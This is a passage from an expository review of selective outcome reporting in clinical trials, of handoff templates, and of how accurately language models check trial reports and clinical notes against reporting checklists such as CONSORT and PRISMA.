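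The researchers left 386 of their 915 planned outcomes (42%) out of their reports and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

| Journal | Trials | Planned outcomes left out | Undeclared outcomes added | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 36 of 58 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 13 of 40 | 25 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 37 of 133 | 53 | 0 of 11 |
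| *The Lancet* | 24 | 86 of 252 | 192 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 214 of 432 | 63 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 67 | 386 of 915 | 365 | 23 of 58 |

Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, but 13 of the 67 reports left out at least one primary outcome. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published results for all 28 primary outcomes in its trials and for fewer than half of the secondary ones.

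The totals depend on the team's decision to follow CONSORT and count each time point as a separate outcome. In one *BMJ* trial, the authors had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years without specifying the time points in advance, and the team counted 21 undeclared outcomes. The authors objected that this exaggerated the problem. Their objection is fair for the totals, since *The BMJ*'s three trials had only 25 undeclared outcomes altogether. The share of trials with any discrepancy, 58 of 67, depends less on how time points are counted.

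COMPare also does not show that the missing results were unfavourable, because nobody outside the trials could see them. Goldacre and colleagues cite a systematic review in which eight studies had examined this question and found that outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials. Neither COMPare nor the review shows how many patients received a worse treatment because of selective reporting.

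### How journals and authors replied

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of them, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. Only one trial, in *The BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

The *New England Journal of Medicine*, though listed as a CONSORT endorser, told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also said it lacked space to report every outcome. Goldacre and colleagues answer that the reports had room for an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that were added without declaration. That answer is weaker for this journal, because cutting all 63 added outcomes would have made room for fewer than a third of the 214 missing ones. But the team had also searched the appendices for the missing outcomes, and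 the trial authors could have said in one sentence that they were omitting some.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that researchers sometimes choose poor outcome measures when planning a trial and should be free to improve them. CONSORT permits this if authors declare the change, but authors in the five journals declared only 13.7% of new outcomes. The editors also considered registry entries unreliable and preferred to check reports against protocols. Readers could not repeat that check for the five *Annals* trials because none had a public protocol dated before the trial began.

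Some editors also made mistakes when they compared reports with plans. The *New England Journal of Medicine* sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the journal was wrong about all six. In one case its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The COMPare team knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it recorded, and both came to light because it had published its data.

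In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors. They judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, though they were assessing responses to their own criticism. One team said that several missing outcomes would appear in a later article and that its main paper had stated this. Goldacre and colleagues could find no such statement in that paper.

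Another team, which had compared drugs for high blood pressure, made the stronger argument that it had fixed its analysis before anyone on the trial learned which patients had received which drug. This is a safeguard because researchers who cannot see the results by group cannot easily pick the favourable ones. However, authors still need to disclose any changes so that readers can judge the reasons.

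### Why a checker needs an outside record

Suppose a trial's plan lists ten outcomes, but the published report fully defines and reports only six of them. A checker with only the report and the CONSORT checklist would find nothing wrong. CONSORT requires authors to explain any changes to their outcomes, but the report contains no sign that there were any. To find the other four, the checker would need a list of outcomes written before the results were known.

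Trial registries are meant to record the outcomes that researchers plan to measure. CONSORT 2025 asks authors for the registration number and access to the protocol, but a checker must still compare the planned outcomes with those reported in the paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could do this themselves, though it took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

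The outside record may also be missing or inconsistent. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before they began. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Authors in that position can later cite whichever version best fits their report.

### Missing harms

Selective reporting of harms is harder to detect because many reports do not explain how researchers collected data on harms, as the review of 184 drug trials showed. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell what the final table leaves out.

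The hepatitis C trial in COMPare is a mild example. Its researchers had registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects as a primary outcome, but the article presented it as a secondary one. The article still reported the figure, one patient of 624, so the change only made it less prominent. COMPare did not count harms separately from other outcomes, so its totals cannot show whether authors leave out harms more often than benefits.

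A registry is also less useful for finding omitted harms, because it lists what researchers planned to measure. If a drug unexpectedly damages a few patients' livers, that harm will not be in the plan. A checker would need the trial's records of individual patients to discover that a report had omitted it, and peer reviewers and readers rarely see those records.

### Facts that have no slot

The person writing a handoff may be willing to pass on a fact but find no heading for it. Bergman, Flanagan and colleagues (2015), in *Mr Smith's been our problem child today…*, recorded 45 pairs of nurses or junior doctors at one American veterans' hospital as they handed over 238 patients. The researchers counted 257 "heads-up" remarks, which warned the next person about something without assigning a task. One patient had been spitting out his medicine the night before. Another kept leaning on his call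 button by accident. A doctor warned a colleague about two patients just out of intensive care, because the person now looking after them might not be used to patients recovering from surgery.

Few templates would ask for any of this, and a doctor might not want to put doubts about a colleague in writing. Bergman and colleagues conclude that even an excellent electronic form cannot replace a conversation. But they did not compare the recordings with the written handoffs, so the study does not show how many of the 257 remarks were missing on paper. They also did not follow the patients to see whether the warnings prevented harm.

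People also leave things out in conversation. One nurse mentioned an unfinished task without saying who would do it, and the nurse taking over had to ask. A form with a line for the person responsible would have made that clear. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, one trainee wrote, "Biggest issue for me is that I forget to mention things", and expected a template to help.

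Some evidence suggests that doctors who use a handoff tool can still lack information they need. Bergman and colleagues describe an earlier study of a computer tool used by doctors across the veterans' health system. In 23% of shifts, doctors needed information that they had not received at the handoff, and in 37% something happened to a patient that nobody had anticipated. The study had no comparison group, so these figures do not show whether the tool made omissions more or less common.

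### The case against standard handoffs

Emily Patterson, who studies work in complex and dangerous settings, set out the case for and against standardisation in *Structuring flexibility* (2008), a commentary that predates I-PASS. She accepts that a fixed format saves time because people need not negotiate what to cover. If both doctors know that the format includes allergies, the receiver can also usually take silence about them to mean that there is nothing to report. That inference is safe only for subjects on the list. If hearing is not on it, a night doctor who is told nothing about Mrs Dunn's hearing may wrongly assume that it is normal.

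Patterson's main objection is to fixing the order of the conversation. She had studied handovers in organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as space shuttle mission control. None used a fixed structure for the spoken update, with the possible exception of nuclear submarines. People began with whatever mattered most, which helped the next person understand the situation quickly and protected the key point from interruptions. Patterson predicted that if hospitals concentrated on the order of topics, staff might exchange paperwork instead of talking, or hold a second, unofficial conversation about what mattered. She also expected that when something went wrong, investigators would blame staff for departing from the format.

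Cohen and Hilligoss (2010), in *The published literature on handoffs in hospitals*, reviewed English-language research up to July 2008. They found that researchers had not clearly defined what it meant to "standardise" a handoff, or fully established that doing so improved patients' outcomes. Handoffs also serve purposes other than safety, and nobody had analysed what hospitals might give up by standardising them. Later trials of the I-PASS format have not settled whether it prevents harm.

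In *Handover patterns*, Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues (2012) analysed 40 handoffs by ten senior intensive-care doctors in Canada who had no required format. Each handoff lasted about three minutes. The doctors moved back and forth between history, test results and interpretation, and did not follow SBAR or two other common structures. The doctors taking over asked roughly four questions per patient. Ilan and colleagues suggest that this apparent disorder may be an efficient way to explain a complicated case. However, they did not assess the quality of the handoffs, so it may equally be a habit that a format would improve.

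Ambe, Brown and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist*, drawing on two years of work with an emergency department. They argue that a clinician can fill in every category without being understood, and that another can skip one and give a safer account of the patient. They accept that structure helps beginners and object mainly to treating a completed list as proof of quality. Their article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often either situation occurs.

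There is even less evidence on written notes. *Evaluation of a Paper-Based Checklist versus an Electronic Handover Tool* compared two SBAR-based forms for patients after heart surgery. Staff as a whole preferred neither, but surgeons seemed more satisfied with paper, possibly because they could describe and draw details of the operation on it. This suggests that a rigid form can exclude useful content. But both forms were structured, so the study cannot show whether a template or a free narrative would omit more information.

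### Do contingency slots and minimum lists answer the criticism?

Supporters of templates can reply that the better ones allow for the unexpected. I-PASS, for example, has a heading for contingency plans and a closing synthesis. Bergman and colleagues recorded doctors giving 30 contingency instructions, such as which antibiotics to start if a patient developed a fever, but nurses giving only two. A prompt might have led the nurses to give more.

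The contingency heading is for events that might happen overnight. Mrs Dunn's suspected clot fits there but her deaf ear does not, so the doctor would have to think to include the deafness in the patient summary.

Defenders can also point out that templates such as CONSORT set only a minimum, and that critics who fault CONSORT for excluding content are objecting to something it was never intended to do. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* describes an Australian standard that likewise requires structured handoffs while keeping time for questions and clarification. This defense is weaker once a hospital or journal uses the list to judge people's work, because an auditor can count missing items far more easily than missing facts that nobody listed. CONSORT already asks for the planned outcomes and any changes to them, and authors left them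 out anyway, so outcome switching does not show that the list is too short.

### Does a checklist crowd out other comments?

Peer reviewers have limited time, and checking for missing items could leave them less of it to judge whether a study is important or new. In *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence* (Blanco, Hren and colleagues, 2019), some editors feared that reviewers who routinely checked reporting would comment less on a study's novelty, clinical interest or implications. The researchers invited 99 editors whom they expected to know the subject well, and 24 completed the survey. Many thought that paid staff should check for completeness instead of reviewers. The researchers did not report how many editors feared that reviewers' comments would suffer, and they recorded what editors expected rather than what reviewers did.

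The trials of journal checks did not measure crowding-out either. In the *BMJ Open* trial, Blanco and colleagues looked for two unwanted effects, extra rejections and late revisions, and found neither. A separate researcher checked the reporting, so the design largely avoided the crowding-out that editors fear. Ramirez and colleagues read reviews from the two reminder trials but counted only requests about the ten listed items.

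Researchers could test for crowding-out directly by counting the comments on importance and novelty in those reviews, with and without the reminder. The effect may well be small, since reminded reviewers raised few of the listed items. A null result would therefore apply only to a light reminder, and reviewers who had to work through a full checklist might behave differently.

Handoff templates may also crowd out useful information. In the nine-hospital study of I-PASS, doctors covered more of the required elements in almost the same time. They may have cut repetition and small talk, or they may have dropped useful facts that had no heading. The researchers scored only the listed elements, so we cannot tell which they did. Crowding-out could also explain why doctors in Argentina reported lost information about as often as before, but so could several other things.

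### Closed items and open slots

A ward that discovers a dangerous omission can add a closed item for it. After Mrs Dunn's night, the ward might add lines for hearing problems and for medicines that nobody should restart. Anyone could check those lines quickly, but most patients would need neither, and the next dangerous omission would probably be something else. Doctors who tried I-PASS in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* wanted a standard format with as few unnecessary steps as possible.

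The ward could instead add an open slot such as "anything else the night doctor should know". The day doctor could use it to record any missing fact about Mrs Dunn, but could also just write "no". A checker could not tell whether the doctor had thought carefully before writing that or was in a hurry to leave.

Even deciding whether an open slot is filled can be difficult. Ilan and colleagues had two people independently label the content of the same 40 handoffs. Under SOAP, another common format for medical notes, one coder found no plan in three handoffs and the other found none in 17. They agreed more closely about the "recommendation" in SBAR, which one found missing from 23 handoffs and the other from 25. The first coder therefore judged that nearly every handoff included a plan but more than half lacked a recommendation, although the two headings sound almost the same. The score depended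 heavily on how each heading was defined and who applied the definition.

More specific requirements can help, and a checker with access to other records can do more than one who has only the note.

| Requirement for Mrs Dunn's note | What a checker can confirm | What the note could still omit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | It names a drug or rules out known allergies | Her deaf ear |
| Patient summary | It contains a summary | The suspected clot |
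| What might go wrong tonight, and what to do | It contains at least one plan | A more serious risk |
| Every test awaiting a result in the laboratory's system | It includes each of those tests | A scan that nobody has ordered yet |

The last requirement resembles COMPare's method. The checker answers yes or no for each entry, but the entries come from the patient's record instead of a committee's general list. This can reveal an omission that can't be seen by reading the note alone, if somebody recorded the missing fact elsewhere and the checker has time to look for it.

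## How well can AI check a text against a published checklist?

The expert at *BMJ Open* needed 87 minutes to check eight items in a manuscript. A language model can go through a whole checklist in a few minutes or less, so a journal could check every submission if the verdicts were reliable. Researchers usually build and test an AI checker in four steps:

1. They split the guideline into questions with a fixed set of answers.
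2. Software finds the passages in the article that bear on each question.
3. A language model answers the question and quotes the text that supports its answer.
4. The researchers compare the answers with those of trained people who assessed the same articles.

Some systems skip the second step and give the model the whole article.

The human answers are an imperfect standard. Zeng and Liu point out in *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence* that reporting guidelines do not specify how to judge whether a paper has met them, so each research team writes its own criteria. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) describe a borderline case in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*. They asked a model whether an abstract mentioned the eligibility criteria for participants. The abstract described the participants only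 as children of parents with a history of depression. The model answered no when the prompt contained one or three worked examples, and yes when it contained five. The experts had answered yes, but a strict reader could reasonably have answered no.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose experts assess 100 checklist items and find 85 reported and 15 missing. An AI checker flags six items as missing and is correct about four of them.

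| | Experts: missing | Experts: reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI: missing | 4 | 2 |
| AI: reported | 11 | 83 |

The checker's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 87%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, is 2 out of 85, or about 2%. Both figures look good, yet the checker overlooked 11 of the 15 omissions. Two other measures make this visible:

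precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%

recall = correct flags ÷ all missing items = 4 ÷ 15 = 27%

F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.38

The same formulas give this checker an F1 of 0.93 for the verdict "reported". An average over both verdicts, or a score dominated by the more common one, can therefore hide a failure to find omissions. A checker that never flagged anything would be 85% accurate here but useless to an editor looking for omissions.

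Medical researchers often use "sensitivity" to mean recall for the positive verdict and "specificity" to mean recall for the negative one. Readers need to know which verdict the researchers treated as positive. If it was "reported", specificity is the share of omissions that the checker caught.

### SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM: from 83 items to 119 questions

Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, tested whether AI can check the separate elements of a checklist item. Three experts turned 83 items from SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010 into 119 questions. Two experts then answered the questions for 200 articles, the protocol and the results paper from each of 100 trials. Both assessed 50 of the articles, and one of them assessed the other 150.

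The CONSORT item on treatments shows why the elements matter. It requires enough detail for another team to replicate the treatment. For drug trials, one of the 119 questions is whether the article gives the dose, the frequency and how long patients take the drug. Suppose a report's only dosing information is "patients took 20 mg twice a day". The report would pass a check for whether it mentions the dosing schedule. Checking each element would show that the duration is missing, so an editor could ask the author for it.

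Twenty-six of the questions depend on an earlier answer. For example, the questions about why a trial stopped early and who made that decision apply only if the report mentions early stopping.

The AI system has two parts. A small language model called PubMedBERT, which the team had trained on annotated trial reports, picks out the sentences relevant to each item. OpenAI's GPT-5 then receives those sentences with the question, the experts' instructions and the permitted answers. If PubMedBERT finds no relevant sentence, the software records "not reported" or, where the question might not apply, "no text to assess". If PubMedBERT overlooks a relevant sentence, the system can therefore wrongly flag an item as missing without GPT-5 processing that sentence.

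On 40 articles that PubMedBERT had not trained on, the system's average F1 was 0.822 (95% confidence interval 0.794 to 0.847). Replacing GPT-5 with Qwen-2.5, a model anyone can download, lowered the score by about two points. When experts chose the sentences, GPT-5's score rose to 0.893, so poor retrieval accounted for roughly two-fifths of the shortfall from a perfect score. In a side test with ten articles and ten questions, the language model's F1 was only 0.476 when it was given the whole article.

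Most questions have one very common answer, which makes a score of 0.822 less impressive. For example, 198 of the 200 articles did not include a consent form. Jiang, Ying and colleagues found in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, an earlier test with the same 119 questions, that always giving the most common answer produced an F1 of 0.764. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.856 in that test. GPT-4o is not necessarily the better checker, because the two tests may have prompted the models and scored the answers differently. The average F1 also covers every kind of answer, so it does not show how many missing elements the system caught.

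Jiang and colleagues found that the models did well when they only had to notice that something was present, but worse when they had to connect two facts. When asked whether a report gave the precision of the estimated treatment effect, such as a confidence interval for the difference between the groups, the models sometimes accepted a confidence interval that belonged to another figure. A wrong answer about whether the authors had adjusted their analysis also led to a wrong answer about whether they had planned the adjustment in advance. The experts found the question about advance planning difficult too, and agreed on it least.

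For six of the test articles, the researchers could compare the system with two experts. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but is steadier when one answer dominates. The experts agreed with each other at 0.841, and the system agreed with their final answers at 0.684. The system cost $1.45 per article, so price is unlikely to stop a journal from using it.

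### Missing items are the hardest to catch

In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), two trained assessors judged each of 150 trial reports on the 37 parts of the 2010 CONSORT checklist, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Sixteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then judged the same reports. He, Bian and colleagues reported the results separately for each verdict.

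| Experts' verdict | Share of 5,550 judgements | F1 of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 69.7% | 0.887 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Non-compliant | 15.3% | 0.385 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Not applicable | 15.0% | 0.579 (GPT-5) |

No model had an F1 score above 0.385 on non-compliant items, the ones an editor most needs to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still right on 80.6% of all judgements because most items were compliant and it recognised those well. He and colleagues also give an overall F1 for each model, but these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-4o's is 0.521, which cannot be the average of its three scores, because two of them are 0.166 and 0.244 and the third cannot exceed 1.

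The experts most often judged reports non-compliant on who carried out the randomisation (87.3% of reports), allocation concealment (62.0%) and the dates of recruitment and follow-up (56.0%). The models often mistook a description of how researchers generated the random sequence for evidence that they had concealed it. A report could therefore pass the check even if readers couldn't tell whether doctors knew which treatment came next.

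The most common error was to label an item "not applicable" when the experts had labelled it non-compliant. Many of these cases involved changes to a trial's methods. If a report did not mention any changes, He and colleagues marked the item non-compliant. But the CONSORT 2010 item covers "important changes", and a trial that changed nothing arguably has nothing to report, so some of these errors may be disagreements about what the item requires.

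The test's design may also have understated the models' ability. Each model had to assess all 37 parts at once and list only the non-compliant and inapplicable ones, so any part it failed to list counted as compliant. The researchers also removed tables and figures, which often show the flow of participants.

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) first compared ten models on ten systematic reviews. GPT-4o recognised 97.3% of the reported items but caught only 33.9% of the missing ones. GPT-5 caught 85.7% of the missing items but wrongly flagged 22.8% of those that were present. A journal using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o would therefore overlook fewer omissions but send authors more unnecessary requests.

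Kataoka and colleagues then ran Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 120 reviews. It correctly identified 95.1% of reported items but only 49.3% of missing ones. Together with its overall accuracy of 78.2%, these figures imply that about 85% of the items it flagged as missing were in fact missing. An editor could therefore mostly trust its flags, but could not assume that an item it marked as reported was really there.

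The failures were concentrated in particular checklist items. For 14 items, Qwen3-Max passed every review that lacked the required information. For example, it passed all 68 reviews that did not properly list and define the outcomes they had looked for, and all 92 that did not describe how they would tabulate or display results. It also wrongly flagged 33 of the 62 reviews that gave a full search strategy. Authors often put the strategy in an appendix, which may explain some of these errors.

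Including the PRISMA checklist in the prompt raised the ten models' average accuracy from 45% to about 79%. The format of the list, such as plain text or a structured data file, hardly mattered.

### Manuscripts before peer review

Most of these tests used published articles, but a journal would run the check while authors can still fix the gaps. Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo tested submitted manuscripts in *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models for Extraction of CONSORT*, presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress. They asked three chatbots to complete the CONSORT checklist for 50 trial reports as submitted to *The BMJ*, and judged the answers against one researcher's assessment.

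| Chatbot (February 2025) | Items given a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts | Correct verdicts, out of all 1,850 items | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 96.0% | 65.3% | 62.6% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemini Advanced 2.0 Flash | 88.0% | 93.4% | 82.2% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 92.9% | 74.3% | 56.1% | 99.4% |

Di Girolamo and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Claude produced accurate checklists in over 90% of cases. That figure excludes items on which a chatbot gave no verdict, which were a fifth of Claude's total.

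They do not specify which verdict the sensitivity refers to. It is probably "not reported", because the figures imply that the verdict covers about 15% of the items, and most submissions that end up in a leading journal report most items. If so, Gemini caught nearly all the omissions it gave a verdict on, a far higher share than any model in He and colleagues' test, and Claude caught just over half. About three in ten of Gemini's flags would still have been false alarms. All 50 manuscripts were later published in *The BMJ*, so they were probably better than the average submission.

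### Right verdict, wrong passage

CONSORT-AI extends the CONSORT checklist with 11 items for trials of AI systems. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 41 such trials in April 2024. The best, a version of GPT-4, matched 86.5% of the verdicts in an earlier human review but only 81.6% of the researchers' own verdicts on the same trials.

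The six models' average accuracy was lowest on the item about "the inclusion and exclusion criteria at the level of the input data", at 48.8%, about what a coin toss would achieve. In a trial of software that reads X-rays, this item requires authors to explain which X-rays the software could accept, as well as which patients could take part. The models may have counted criteria for patients as criteria for data. Luo and colleagues also report "recall" for each item, but their formula divides correct findings by all findings, which gives precision, so those figures do not measure how much the models missed.

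Even a correct verdict may come with the wrong supporting text. In 29 of the 41 trials, the GPT-4 model and the researchers chose different passages for at least one item. Luo and colleagues required an exact match, so some of the differences may be harmless, and they found no invented quotations. *RAPID* (2025) reports a similar gap for a tool that retrieves passages before answering. The tool's verdicts were right for 92.1% of CONSORT items in 50 trials, but its supporting text matched the human annotators' for only 81.1%. An editor who receives the wrong passage still has to search the manuscript, which uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

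### Newer models

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026. STROBE is the reporting guideline for observational studies, in which researchers follow or compare people without assigning treatments. Across 17 rheumatology articles, both models agreed completely with all five human reviewers on simple items, such as the study's objectives and limitations.

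The models did much worse on how the authors had dealt with people lost to follow-up. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the most senior reviewer less often than chance would predict (AC1 −0.252). Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models looked for an explicit statement, while an experienced reader could work out the answer from a table or flow chart. On sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions, the models agreed more with the senior reviewer than with the authors' own checklists. An AI check might therefore catch some checklists that authors have filled in too generously. But all 17 articles came with a completed checklist and appeared in leading journals, so the models had few omissions to find.

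The choice of model can decide whether a trial report passes. Tsybulnik and colleagues compared three models on the same 20 reports, using a pass mark of 90%. ChatGPT-4o passed five reports, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none. Agreement between pairs of models on individual items ranged from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.49. The models agreed almost completely on whether a report gave its background and objectives, and disagreed most on whether it gave the reason the trial had ended. Nobody assessed the reports by hand, so the study does not show which model was right.

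Newer models have not clearly solved the problem in these tests. Kataoka and colleagues later tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on ten reviews, and the models' accuracy of 80% to 81% was close to that of several older models. But AI models have improved quickly since these tests, so results from 2024 and 2025 may understate what a current checker can do.

### Item-by-item verdicts outside medicine

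AI developers use AI judges in much the same way. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to one question or one kind of question, and ask a judge whether an answer meets each criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such decisions in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* The models judged research reports written by AI systems and long logs of AI systems working on software. Two groups of people independently labelled every decision, agreed on 90.4%, and then settled the rest.

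The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of satisfied criteria that a judge correctly marks as satisfied and the percentage of unmet criteria that it correctly marks as unmet. A judge that marks every criterion as satisfied scores 50%. The hypothetical checker with 87% accuracy would score 62%.

| Judge | Research reports | Software logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
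| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best AI judge for each kind of text was about as reliable as the human judges. Even at the top score of 94.7%, checking a report against 37 criteria would produce about two wrong verdicts.

These results are much better than those for CONSORT and PRISMA, and newer models are only one possible reason. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous, combined several conditions or required information from outside the text. The remaining criteria were closed items, whereas many CONSORT items combine several elements or apply only to some trials. The judges also assessed one criterion at a time. When they assessed four or five together, every model tested did worse on the software logs, often by more than ten points, but grouping made little difference on the research reports.

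Some errors resembled those in the medical tests. The judges sometimes treated partial evidence as full compliance, or added requirements that the criterion did not contain. On average, the errors of the three models in the table overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for software logs, so a second model could reveal many of the first one's errors. Asking the same model three to five times and taking the majority verdict also helped, though it cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

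### Has AI feedback made published reports more complete?

No trial appears to have randomised manuscripts to an AI check and then compared the completeness of the published articles. Zeng and Liu, who are planning a systematic review of AI checkers with colleagues, wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet brought together the evidence on how well the tools perform or how useful they are.

A few studies come close to the question. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an assistant that gave authors feedback on their answers to the checklist of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The researchers examined 234 submissions to the assistant and what changed when authors resubmitted a paper. The changes show that authors can act on the feedback, but without a control group they don't show how much authors would have revised anyway. *Can LLM feedback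 enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised study of about 20,000 peer reviews at ICLR, another AI conference. The AI's feedback encouraged reviewers to make vague comments more specific, and the study examined review quality.

An AI system can also add missing information itself. Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts of 651 surgical trials using the full articles (*Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline for surgical trial*). The average completeness score rose from 9.1 out of 25 to 16.5 in a 250-word version and 17.1 in a 300-word version. GPT-4o also scored the abstracts, so it may have favoured its own wording, although its scores had agreed fairly well with those of experts on 20 abstracts. This method can only move facts from the article into the abstract, so if the article doesn't describe allocation concealment, its authors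 still have to supply that information.

Accurate flags might achieve little if authors ignore them. In the trials of reminders to peer reviewers, authors adequately reported only about 55% of the items that reviewers had raised. False alarms could make this worse by teaching authors to dismiss the AI's flags.

A journal could test this by sending an AI-written list of missing elements with the editor's decision letter for a random half of manuscripts. Assessors who did not know which manuscripts had received the list would then score the published articles. With 243 published articles, as in CONSORT-PR, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of eight percentage points, compared with the gain of about 18 points that the human expert achieved at *BMJ Open*.

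## Can a template reveal what an AI-written clinical note left out?

A template can reveal only the omissions it has an item for, whether a person or an AI wrote the note. To find others, a checker has to compare the note with its source, such as the patient's record or a transcript of the consultation. AI judges do this badly when asked only an open question such as "is anything missing?" They do better, though still not well, when they first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the note.

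### AI notes written to a template

In April 2023, a New York hospital introduced a required electronic handoff note for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Checks three and six months later found that the notes still varied in completeness. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system built to write the notes in the same format.

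Software rules filled in the closed parts of the template by copying laboratory results, vital signs, medicines, requests for specialist advice and radiologists' conclusions from the record. Llama 2, an early language model, wrote the open parts, including the history of the illness, the possible diagnoses and the immediate plan. It could process only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a second model picked out the sentences most likely to matter. A fact in a sentence that the second model did not select could not reach the note.

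The researchers used the records of 1,600 patients, 1,500 to train the system and 100 to test it. Three emergency physicians then rated the AI note and the physician's original note for 50 of the test patients.

| Measure | AI notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases shared with a reference note (ROUGE-2, automatic) | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| Consistency with the source records (SCALE, automatic) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
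| Completeness, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The AI notes scored higher than the physicians' notes on the automatic measures but lower on every human rating. The similarity measure favoured the model because the reference notes were physicians' notes edited by the research team, and the model had learned from 1,500 notes edited in the same way. The score for consistency with the records penalised physicians for using shorthand and for adding things they knew that weren't in the records. Neither measure shows whether a note contains what the next doctor needs.

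Omissions were among the more serious faults. Of the 150 safety ratings for completeness (three raters, 50 notes), 13 put the AI note at the second most severe level, after life-threatening. Because each note had three raters, those 13 ratings must have come from at least five notes. No physician's note received that rating. The raters judged that the few invented statements posed little or no risk. They had helped to design the system, which might have made them generous towards it.

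A later study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), tested I-PASS summaries that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 50 emergency patients. The clinicians on duty gave them a median usefulness rating of 4 out of 5 and had safety concerns about 6% of the cases. Six comments noted missing medicines, laboratory results or other essential details. In eight comments, clinicians disagreed with how the AI had described details such as the patient's stability or vital signs. A summary can therefore fill the illness severity heading and still mislead the reader. The study had no comparison group of summaries in another format, so it can't show whether I-PASS reduced omissions.

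Stanford also used a template in a ten-week pilot in 2025. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the hospital's own doctors designed the format, and 11 physicians received AI-written drafts each morning. The summaries still left out clinically relevant information. TechTarget quotes the researchers as writing that physicians could identify these omissions during review and that the omissions did not change immediate decisions about care, though physicians can report only the omissions they notice.

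### Do AI notes omit more than doctors' notes?

The clearest counts of omissions come from discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, without knowing which was which. Two reviewers checked each summary for errors against all the notes from the stay.

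| Average errors per summary | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented statements | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in total errors between the AI and physician summaries. Ten of the 11 errors that reviewers thought could cause permanent harm were omissions, five in the AI summaries and five in the physicians'. Yet the reviewers liked both kinds about equally and rated their overall quality similarly. They found the AI summaries less comprehensive but more concise and easier to follow, so the overall ratings did not show the extra omissions.

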